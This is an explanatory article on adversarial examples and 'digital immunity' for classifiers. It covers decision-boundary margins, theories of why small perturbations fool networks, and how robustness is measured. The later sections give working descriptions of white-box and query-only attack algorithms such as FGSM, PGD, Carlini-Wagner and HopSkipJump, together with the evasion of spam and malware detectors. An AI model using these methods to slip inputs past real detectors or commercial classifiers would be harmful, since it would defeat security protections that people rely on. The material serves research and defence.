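# Digital immunity for intelligent systems: protecting learned decision boundaries against adversarial attacks

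## What is a learned decision boundary, and what would make it immune?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into kinds of animal. In machine learning, an algorithm creates the sorting rule by adjusting numbers inside the program until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples. The program then applies that rule to unlabelled inputs. An attacker can often cause a wrong answer by slightly altering an input. Researchers have studied this weakness in spam filters since the early 2000s, and in 2013 they found it in neural networks that otherwise made very few mistakes. "Digital immunity" is a loose name for making deployed systems resist such changes.

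### Scores, boundaries and margins

Most classifiers compute a score for each class from the input and choose the class with the highest score. A classifier of handwritten digits computes ten scores and answers "3" if the score for 3 is highest. If someone gradually changes the image so that the score for 8 rises and the score for 3 falls, at some point the two tie, and beyond that point the answer is 8. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the top two scores tie. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer.

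An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. We can measure the distance between two images, as we can between two towns on a map. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. With only two classes, A and B, one number does the job of two: the score for A minus the score for B. Say that training has settled on

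3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

The answer is A where this score is positive and B where it is negative. The boundary is the straight line where the score is zero. At the point (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the answer is A.

The distance from the point to the line depends on how distance is measured. Under the ordinary straight-line measure, written ℓ2, the quickest way to lower the score is to move directly against the direction (3, 4), which lowers it by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of movement. The score of 8 therefore reaches zero after 8/5 = 1.6 units, at the boundary point (2.04, −0.28). The other common measure, ℓ∞, counts only the largest change to any single value, so both coordinates can change by the full amount at once. Lowering each by t lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the distance to the boundary is 8/7 ≈ 1.14. Because the margin differs between the two measures, a margin is hard to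 interpret unless its measure is given.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula this short gives the distance to it. Finding that distance requires a search for the nearest point on the boundary, and the search can miss that point.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, without changing the input's true class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly identifies a panda in one picture but gives a different answer for a second picture that looks the same to a human. The definition requires the true class to stay the same because replacing the panda with a bus can also change the model's answer, but the new answer would be correct.

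Researchers usually cap the size of the change, called the perturbation budget ε, to keep the true class fixed. For images, a common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, which lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. An input whose margin exceeds the budget is safe from every attack within it. In the two-dimensional example, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can lower the score at (3, 1) by at most 7, to 1, so the answer remains A. A budget of 1.2 can lower the score by 8.4, which is enough to change the answer.

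Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, regardless of how close they are to the boundary. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. If we add a second class A point, (2, 0), to the example, its score is 6 + 0 − 5 = 1, so the classifier gets both points right and its clean accuracy is 100%. But the new point's ℓ∞ margin is only 1/7 ≈ 0.14. An attack with a budget of 0.5 can push it across the boundary but can't do the same to the first point, so robust accuracy is 50%.

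For a real network, testers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, so the estimate can be too high but not too low.

All of this concerns attacks on the inputs of a finished model, which security researchers call evasion. The margin helps in analyzing these attacks, in which the boundary stays fixed and the attacker changes the input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns a bad boundary, which requires separate remedies.

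### From spam filters to neural networks

The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces research on evasion to work on spam around 2004, ten years before the work on image recognition with which many accounts begin. It calls the later date a misconception. Spammers had learned to get past filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When the filters began to catch these emails, the spammers found new tricks.

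In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this contest as a mathematical game. Their filter adds up the evidence for or against spam from each feature of an email, and it blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. The spammer can change features, but each change has a cost. His best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues named the "minimum cost camouflage". The cost of this camouflage is effectively a margin, measured in cost to the spammer instead of distance. The game also contains an early form of the budget, because the spammer stops altering an email when the cost exceeds what he gains by getting it through, since a message that no longer sells the product is of no use to him.

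The spammer in this game knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that real attackers rarely do, and devised efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set out such a model under those headings in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, and tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker pushes the score as far into the harmless region as the distance cap allows, because a defender could undo an attack that only just crosses the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. They also noted that the subject matter often restricts an attacker's capability more than a simple cap does. For example,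 removing content from a PDF is not feasible, and adding content can change several features at once.

They compared two levels of attacker knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained model itself and can calculate which small change lowers the score fastest. This is now usually called a white-box attack. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects similar data, labels it with the target's outputs if she can get them, trains a stand-in and attacks that, hoping that what fools the stand-in will also fool the target. A black-box attacker, in the now standard sense, knows even less and sees only the model's outputs, but training a stand-in is still one of her main tools.

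People who write malware and spam want to avoid detection, so few were surprised when they succeeded. It was more surprising that classifiers could be fooled by tiny changes to ordinary photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and coined the term "adversarial examples". This meant looking for the nearest point in another class's region. That point can't feasibly be found exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximate search, which may overstate the true margins. The distances it found were still tiny. From a range of ordinary photographs, they produced near-identical copies that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled "ostrich".

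Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits show how far clean and robust accuracy can diverge. Two small networks made no errors on their training images and erred on about 1.6% of new ones. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. The researchers changed each image as much as needed instead of fixing a budget in advance, so the zero is not strictly a robust accuracy, but it does show where the boundary was. Random noise did far less harm. Even with noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, which made the digits hard for people to read, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The boundary was therefore very close to the images, but only in particular directions that a deliberate search finds easily and random noise rarely hits.

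The stand-in attack also worked, but only some of the time. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool the larger of the two networks, and those images also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it. Images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time.

### The immune metaphor

"Digital immunity" is a metaphor without a fixed definition. Gartner (2022), a business advisory firm, applied it to the general reliability of software and forecast that organisations investing in it would cut their downtime by 80% by 2025. This use concerns bugs and outages more than deceived classifiers.

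The use of "digital immunity" most closely tied to decision boundaries comes from a group at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland and its Ukrainian partners, with support from a NATO science programme. *Digital clones and digital immunity* (Branytskyi, Golovianko and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as the capability of smart systems to "operate robustly in adversarial conditions". This definition gives a goal but no way to measure it. Elsewhere the group writes that immunity requires reliable boundaries between critical decisions, and that a "digital vaccine" of deliberately misleading samples should protect the vulnerable zones beside those boundaries. The usual name for this method is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs.

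The group's own account of its predecessors shows how far the word stretches. Terziyan, Gryshko and Golovianko (2021), in *Taxonomy of generative adversarial networks for digital immunity of Industry 4.0 systems*, want a self-protection that the system learns, with one neural network inventing attacks while another learns to withstand them. They contrast this with an earlier "digital immune system" by the writer Termanini, in which a reasoning engine studies past cyberattacks and predicts the next. One scheme reshapes the classifier, and the other stands guard outside it. (The similar phrase "model immunization" refers to altering a model before release so that harmful retraining fails, not to resisting deceptive inputs, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that small changes in the retraining often defeat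 it.)

In February 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme named Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD. According to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), existing defences protected against particular attacks chosen in advance and failed against others. GARD aimed to find defences against the many attacks possible in a given situation. Hava Siegelmann, who managed the programme, offered the immune system as a model because it "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack" and so responds better the next time. The programme also meant to explore many directions outside biology.

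GARD left behind mostly testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists Armory, a platform for repeatable trials of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models; APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors in the physical world; and a collection of teaching examples from Google. IBM had built the toolbox before the programme took it up, and Bruce Draper, a later GARD manager, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD "made it better". These tools are useful, but the page does not list the broad defence that the programme announced in 2019.

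One difficulty with the metaphor is that it conflates three abilities that a machine can have separately. One is a boundary that is hard to cross. It is more like skin than the immune response Siegelmann describes, and it works without detecting an attack. A wide margin stops every change smaller than itself, including changes nobody has thought of yet, and a defender can try to measure it before any attack.

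A system can also respond to attacks at run time. The classifier may keep its narrow margins while another process inspects each input and rejects it or tries to clean it. Some researchers have borrowed directly from biology. *RAILS* (Hero and Rajapakse, 2021), for example, describes an algorithm that imitates the way immune cells adapt to a new pathogen. An attacker can study any such process too, and a white-box attacker can plan against it.

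Finally, memory of past attacks protects a system when those attacks are repeated. It is less useful against opponents who adapt, such as the spammers Dalvi and colleagues described, who switched to a new trick each time the filters learned the old one. A stored attack helps against a new one only to the extent that the two share features, and attackers have good reason to make them different.

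## Why does a small change carry an input across the boundary?

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that the boundary ran very close to their images, but they could not explain why. They guessed that the images a model gets wrong lie in many tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, too rare for ordinary test images to land in. Researchers have since offered several other explanations but had not reached a consensus by 2024, according to Gao, Lu and colleagues in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

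Some explanations address why a deliberately chosen change is more likely to cross the boundary than random noise of the same size. Other explanations try to show why training produces a boundary near the data when a more distant one might classify the same images equally well.

### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that linear behaviour alone can let a small change carry an input across the boundary, provided the input has many dimensions. The paper rejects the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

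A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and assigns the image to class A if the total is positive. One image scores 0.5. An attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, all by the same amount t. Together, these changes lower the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × t = 30.72t. The score reaches zero when t is about 0.0163, or slightly more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

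If noise shifts each value by the same 0.0163 but up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of 3,072 random signs is typically about √3,072 ≈ 55, rather than 3,072, so the score typically moves by only 0.009, or 1/55 of what the attacker achieved. The noise would have to shift every value by about 0.9, nearly the full brightness range, to typically move the score by 0.5.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them largely from linear pieces because such networks are easier to train. To test whether networks behave almost linearly near an image, they calculated which way to move each pixel just once, at the original image, and then took a single straight step. On handwritten digits, with a step of 0.25 per pixel, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network misclassified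 89.4%. If the network's scores changed direction sharply near the images, one straight step would often fail to cause an error.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison with noise to curved boundaries. They proved that if the boundary near an image is flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, where d is the number of input values. An attacker who can move only within m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one, or only ten times as long when m is 1% of d. On 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, the measured lengths exceeded this prediction by at most 10%. In one demonstration, the change consisted entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network classified the altered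 image as a pineapple.

This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' networks tolerated so much noise, but not why their margins were small. The theorem gives only the ratio between the length of noise needed to cross the boundary and the length of the best attack. That ratio would still be √d if every margin were ten times wider.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the accumulation argument. The score is also a sum over the input values, so it should grow along with the attacker's influence. If the image above had four times as many values of the same kind, its score would be 2 instead of 0.5, and the attacker would still need to change each value by 0.0163. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had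 an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. The experiment shows that the number of pixels alone is not the cause, but it doesn't rule out every effect of dimension, because enlarging a picture adds hardly any new information.

They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the quickest way across its boundary is to turn the black half grey and then white, which changes the true class. Linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions was harmless here because the classifier had learned the right direction.

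### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation begins with the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training penalises the boundary only for errors on the training images, which all lie in that part. Outside it, the boundary can lean at almost any angle, including one that brings it very close to the data.

Suppose that every class A image is at the point (1, 0) and every class B image is at (−1, 0). A classifier with the score x₁ separates the classes with an ℓ2 margin of 1. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same answer on every image, because x₂ is always zero, but its margin at (1, 0) is 1/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.1. An attacker crosses this second boundary by moving almost entirely along x₂, a direction in which the training images don't vary.

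Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary usually changes some answers, but it can change very few. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in another. In that case, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the answer for only 0.2% of the images.

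Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, since an upright boundary would do just as well. A direction in which the data vary little can happen to help fit a few awkward training examples, and a learning algorithm will use it unless something discourages it. In linear classifiers, they controlled the tilt with regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler solutions. Strong regularisation moved the boundary towards the one halfway between the average images of the two classes.

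The case for tilting is weaker for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that general-purpose regularisation did not significantly reduce the vulnerability of their networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why altered images that fool adversarially trained networks look more like real ones. But if tilting were the cause, the nearest errors would lie outside the region that real data occupy, and at least one experiment found them inside it.

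### Errors close to almost every point

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which sphere a point belongs to. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.

Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the network by moving points along their own sphere, so that each altered point still belonged to its original class. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the altered points stayed within the data, a boundary that leans only outside the data can't explain these errors.

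When inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere, a small change can carry one across the boundary because almost all of the sphere's surface is close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from the other inputs when they all sit in a cap around one pole. Even then, if the cap covers 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere, its edge nearly reaches the equator, so most inputs are close to an error.

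Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a limit that holds for any classifier of these spheres. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of the values fall. An accuracy of 99% gives 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. Doubling that distance requires a value of 4.65, which means reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million.

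Researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances came close to this limit. So on this problem, the networks' margins were about as wide as their error rates allowed, and widening them much would have required making fewer errors.

One of the three designs suited the spheres problem especially well because its boundary was always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Trained on 50 million points, it learned a perfect boundary that had no adversarial examples. Trained on only a million, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but its ellipsoid was wrong along most of its 500 axes, and an attacker could find points it misclassified. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, based on a graph of which data points lie near one another, that also produces a robust classifier for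 the spheres.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues extended the geometric argument to images, which they treated as points in the cube of all possible pixel values. They showed that, under certain conditions, most images in a class are either misclassified or close to an image that is, whatever the classifier. The main condition is that the images are not packed too densely into any part of the cube. Photographs may well violate it, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static and recognisable pictures occupy a minute fraction of the space. Nobody knows their true density, so the theorem does not settle the question for real images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

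### Patterns that people do not use

The explanations so far treat closeness to the boundary as a defect of the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice or use. Training favors anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns. An attacker can then change them without changing anything a person would call the object.

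Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a wrong class at random and altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

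The new training set would be useless to a person because the labels have nothing to do with what the pictures show. But the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. It can only have learned this from the small alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also appear in pictures of real cats and dogs.

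In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues made the visible content misleading. They labeled each image with the class after its own on the list, rather than a random wrong class, so all the dogs, for example, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then get real dogs wrong every time. The network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly.

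The hypothesis also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same faint patterns, so a change to those patterns misleads both.

The experiment shows that attacks can alter useful patterns, but not that such patterns are the whole cause. If they were, training on images without them should produce a robust network. Gao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Ang Li and three co-authors, who found that networks trained only on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. Gao and colleagues also doubt that the two kinds of feature are separate. They think a fragile pattern may be part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would remove something that a robust classifier needs.

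### Too little data, too few parameters

The ellipsoid that became perfect with more data suggests another cause, which is that learning a wide margin takes more data than learning to classify correctly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves a version of this for data that form two overlapping clouds, one for each class, in d dimensions. At a suitable level of overlap, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with high clean accuracy. Learning one that also withstands perturbations within a fixed ℓ∞ budget takes a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

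How many extra examples robust training needs depends on the data. In a second problem, where each input value is either +1 or −1 before the attack, a classifier can round every value back to the nearer of the two, which largely removes the need for extra examples. Photographs can't be corrected so easily, but they don't form two simple clusters either, so we can't tell from the theorem how many more of them robust training would need.

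Bubeck and Sellke made a similar argument about the size of the network in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, published in 2021. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest amount by which the score can change per unit of movement in the input. A small L guarantees a wide margin, because an attacker who needs to lower the score by s has to move at least s/L. For a network with p parameters (its adjustable numbers) that fits n training examples in d dimensions, they showed that

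L ≳ √(nd/p),

where the symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constants and slowly growing factors".

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 10 million parameters would have an L of at least about √15.4 ≈ 3.9. Lowering this bound to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, although roughly 50,000 can be enough just to fit the labels. These figures leave out the unknown constants, so they indicate only the scale of the requirement.

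The law applies only if the labels contain some noise, the network fits the training data closely enough to fit part of that noise, and the inputs are spread out in much the same way as Gilmer and colleagues' points. If real images vary in far fewer than d independent ways, that smaller number replaces d and the required network size falls. The law gives the minimum size at which a smooth solution is possible, but does not guarantee that training a larger network will find one.

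### The Iowa result

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier compresses its input and bases its decision on a small part of the available information, so an attacker only has to change that part. The paper by Gao and colleagues develops this hypothesis, which came from the same university. In February 2026 the University of Iowa (2026) announced the work as mathematical evidence for why AI systems remain easy to trick.

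Most earlier work compared the effect of an attack with that of random noise. Gao and colleagues compare a neural network with the best possible classifier when both are under attack. They take the best possible classifier to be one that chooses the class of the nearest known data point.

The central example uses d fixed random patterns, each with d values. An image is the sum of all the patterns, with each one either added or subtracted, which gives 2ᵈ images. The label depends only on whether the last pattern was added or subtracted. A random pattern has a length of about √d, and images with different labels are at least a fixed multiple of √d apart. The nearest-point classifier can therefore withstand a change of order √d.

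Suppose that a linear network outputs exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other on all of these images. The other patterns overlap with the last one and would disturb the output, so the network has to ignore every component of the last pattern that the others could have contributed. This leaves a single direction, in which the last pattern's component is typically about 1 in size, however large d is. Cancelling that component is enough to reach the network's boundary, so the network's margin is only about 1/√d of the best possible one, or about 1/55 for an image with 3,072 values.

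Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on small linear networks with d = 12. Of 50 training runs, 20 classified all the training data correctly, and in 18 of those the weights pointed in the expected direction. In these 18, the attack needed on average 36% of the change the best classifier would have withstood, close to the predicted 33%.

There is much less evidence from photographs. Gao and colleagues took four pictures of English springer spaniels and found the change that made a large image classifier classify each one as an Afghan hound. The change was 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture in their set. The theory predicted 3% to 8%, and for one dog the prediction was less than half the measured value. Half the distance to another photograph is also a poor estimate of the change an ideal classifier could withstand, since much of the difference between two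 dog pictures comes from pose and background.

The proofs are exact for linear networks, but extending them to ordinary networks relies on approximations that hold close to a given image, and the estimate of the gap treats the relevant directions as random. The paper concludes that robustness "can be only" 1/√d of the best possible and calls for work on more general data and networks. The university's announcement went further, describing neural networks as "fundamentally limited" with high-dimensional data. A two-page summary by the same group is more cautiously titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

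Other recent work also links fragility to compression. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, 2025) attributes fragility to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs another. The paper presents this as an addition to explanations based on the data, not a replacement. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2026) reports that the kinds of structure that make a network easy to shrink conflict with robustness, even under adversarial training.

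### Is immunity impossible?

None of these results proves that robustness is impossible. Several of them include a robust classifier: the perfect ellipsoid, the nearest-point rule in the Iowa example, and the rounding step in Schmidt and colleagues' second problem. The theorems that apply to every classifier rely on assumptions about the data that photographs may not satisfy. Some researchers also argue that robustness must lower accuracy on clean inputs somewhat, but even if they are right, a robust classifier could still exist.

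People recognise a panda just as easily after an attacker has shifted every pixel by 8/255, so human vision shows that a rule with wide margins exists for most photographs. This is partly true by definition, because the "true class" of a photograph is whatever people see in it. It still matters for the impossibility claim, because the problem is then to learn a rule that already exists.

People are also somewhat vulnerable, however. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool a group of neural networks, then flashed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The budget was 32/255, four times the common one. The volunteers had to choose between two classes, and the alterations made them more likely to choose the wrong one. The same alterations caused fewer errors when flipped upside down before being added, so degraded image quality alone did not explain the effect.

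In a 2023 *Nature Communications* study, Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial changes can influence people even without a time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked like a cat in any ordinary sense, but people still chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of the 255 steps. The influence was slight, shifting a forced choice between near-identical pictures, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently name the wrong object.

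The comparison is slightly biased against the networks, because nobody can carry out a white-box attack on a person. Both experiments used neural networks as stand-ins for the brain, and a better stand-in should give a stronger attack. Gaziv and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2023. Fairly small changes generated with adversarially trained networks strongly altered people's answers, while changes of the same size generated with ordinary networks had hardly any effect. The human margin is therefore narrower than the earlier experiments suggested, but no one can tell how much narrower without access to the brain's own calculations.

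## How is the distance to the boundary measured?

A successful attack puts an upper limit on an input's margin, because the boundary can be no farther away than the altered input that crossed it. Proving that no change up to a certain size alters the answer gives a lower limit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that proofs are much harder in practice, but that an attack that often fails may give an upper limit too loose to be useful.

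Suppose a tester has ten images. The model misclassifies one before any attack, so clean accuracy is 90%. The other nine have margins of 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. With a budget of 8/255, a perfect attacker can push five of the nine across the boundary, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. But if the tester's attack finds only the crossings at 1, 2 and 4, six images remain correct and the tester reports 60%.

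A proof method errs in the other direction, by underestimating robust accuracy. If it can prove safety at 8/255 only for the images with margins of 12 and 20, it guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 20%. The two results together show only that the true figure is between 20% and 60%.

When an attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the image is safe or the attack missed a boundary crossing. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into attacks that miss fewer crossings.

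### Searching for the nearest crossing

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which lists how quickly an output changes with each input value. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so a single calculation gives the nearest point on the boundary, but a neural network's gradient varies from point to point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dealt with this by treating the network as linear, taking the step that would reach the boundary if it were, and then repeating the calculation from the new point. With two classes and a score f that is zero on the boundary, each step is

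r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x and ‖∇f(x)‖ is its ℓ2 length. For the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point (3, 1), the score is 8 and the gradient is (3, 4), so the step is −(8/25)(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28). Its length is 1.6, which is the exact margin.

A curved boundary takes more steps. If the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and the point (3, 0) is 2 units away from it. The first step moves the point to (1.67, 0), the second to (1.13, 0) and the third to (1.01, 0). The steps approach the circle without crossing it, so DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

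With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class, steps towards the nearest boundary and then estimates again. The method is greedy, so it may reach a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave no guarantee against this, but the distances they found were very small. For GoogLeNet, which classifies ordinary photographs, the average distance was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. On a smaller network, DeepFool took about a second per image to find about the same distances that Szegedy and colleagues' original search found in more than 50 seconds.

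Carlini and Wagner spent far more computation to get closer to the minimum. Their attack picks a wrong class t and looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ).

The first term penalises large changes. The second contains g, the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the score for t, or zero if no other score is higher. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

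The linear example shows why c matters. Moving a distance δ straight towards the boundary lowers the score from 8 to 8 − 5δ, so until it reaches the boundary, the attack minimises δ² + c(8 − 5δ), which is smallest at δ = 2.5c. With c = 0.4, the search stops after 1 unit, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. The smallest c that reaches the boundary, 1.6 units away, is 0.64. A larger c does no harm in this example, but in a neural network it makes the search move towards class t while giving little weight to distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 steps for each value.

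They also tested seven formulas for the second term. The worst was based on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a class. Earlier work had mostly used this formula, but it produced changes about three times as large as the best one did. To estimate an ordinary margin, a tester can run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the smallest change.

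Carlini and Wagner's attacks showed that a loose upper limit on the distance to the boundary can be misleading. A defence called defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded against it on every image tested, so the 0.5% had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

### Searching within a fixed budget

A tester who wants only the robust accuracy at 8/255 can look for any boundary crossing within that budget, not just the nearest one. The attack can therefore use the whole budget to try to make the model as wrong as possible.

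The quickest such attack is the single straight step that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014 to test whether networks are nearly linear. Its usual name is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which rises as the model does worse on the true class y. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

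FGSM needs only one gradient, but it relies on that gradient staying roughly right for the whole step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's on small images, and about 25 times as large on GoogLeNet. They measured the changes by ℓ2 length, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it is designed for ℓ∞ and changes every pixel by the full amount.

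Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Under ℓ∞, the update is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ),

where η is the step size and P is the projection, which moves any value that has gone too far back to the edge of the allowed range. Take a pixel with a brightness of 100 out of 255, a budget of 8 and a step of 3. Three steps upward would bring it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel can move back down. The search may start from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and testers often run it several times from different random points because one run can get stuck.

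### Attacks that see only the answers

All of the attacks above need access to the model's internals. An attacker on a commercial service may see only the final answer, such as "dog", without any scores. Small changes to the original image usually leave that answer the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to take from there.

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that the model already puts in a different class from the original and gradually moves it towards the original. At each step it proposes a small random move, mostly along the boundary and slightly towards the original. It keeps the move if the model still puts the image in a different class from the original, and discards it otherwise. The paper reports that the final image differs from the original about as little as those produced by gradient-based attacks.

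Random proposals waste many queries, which a service may limit or charge for. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, uses queries to estimate a direction to move in. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original image and a misclassified one. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then tries many tiny random changes at that point. The changes that leave the answer wrong point, on average, away from the original class's region, and their average approximates the direction the gradient would give. The attack moves in that direction, returns to the boundary by halving again, and repeats the process.

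*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary exactly. If a change of a given size causes an error in one direction but not in another, the first direction is better.

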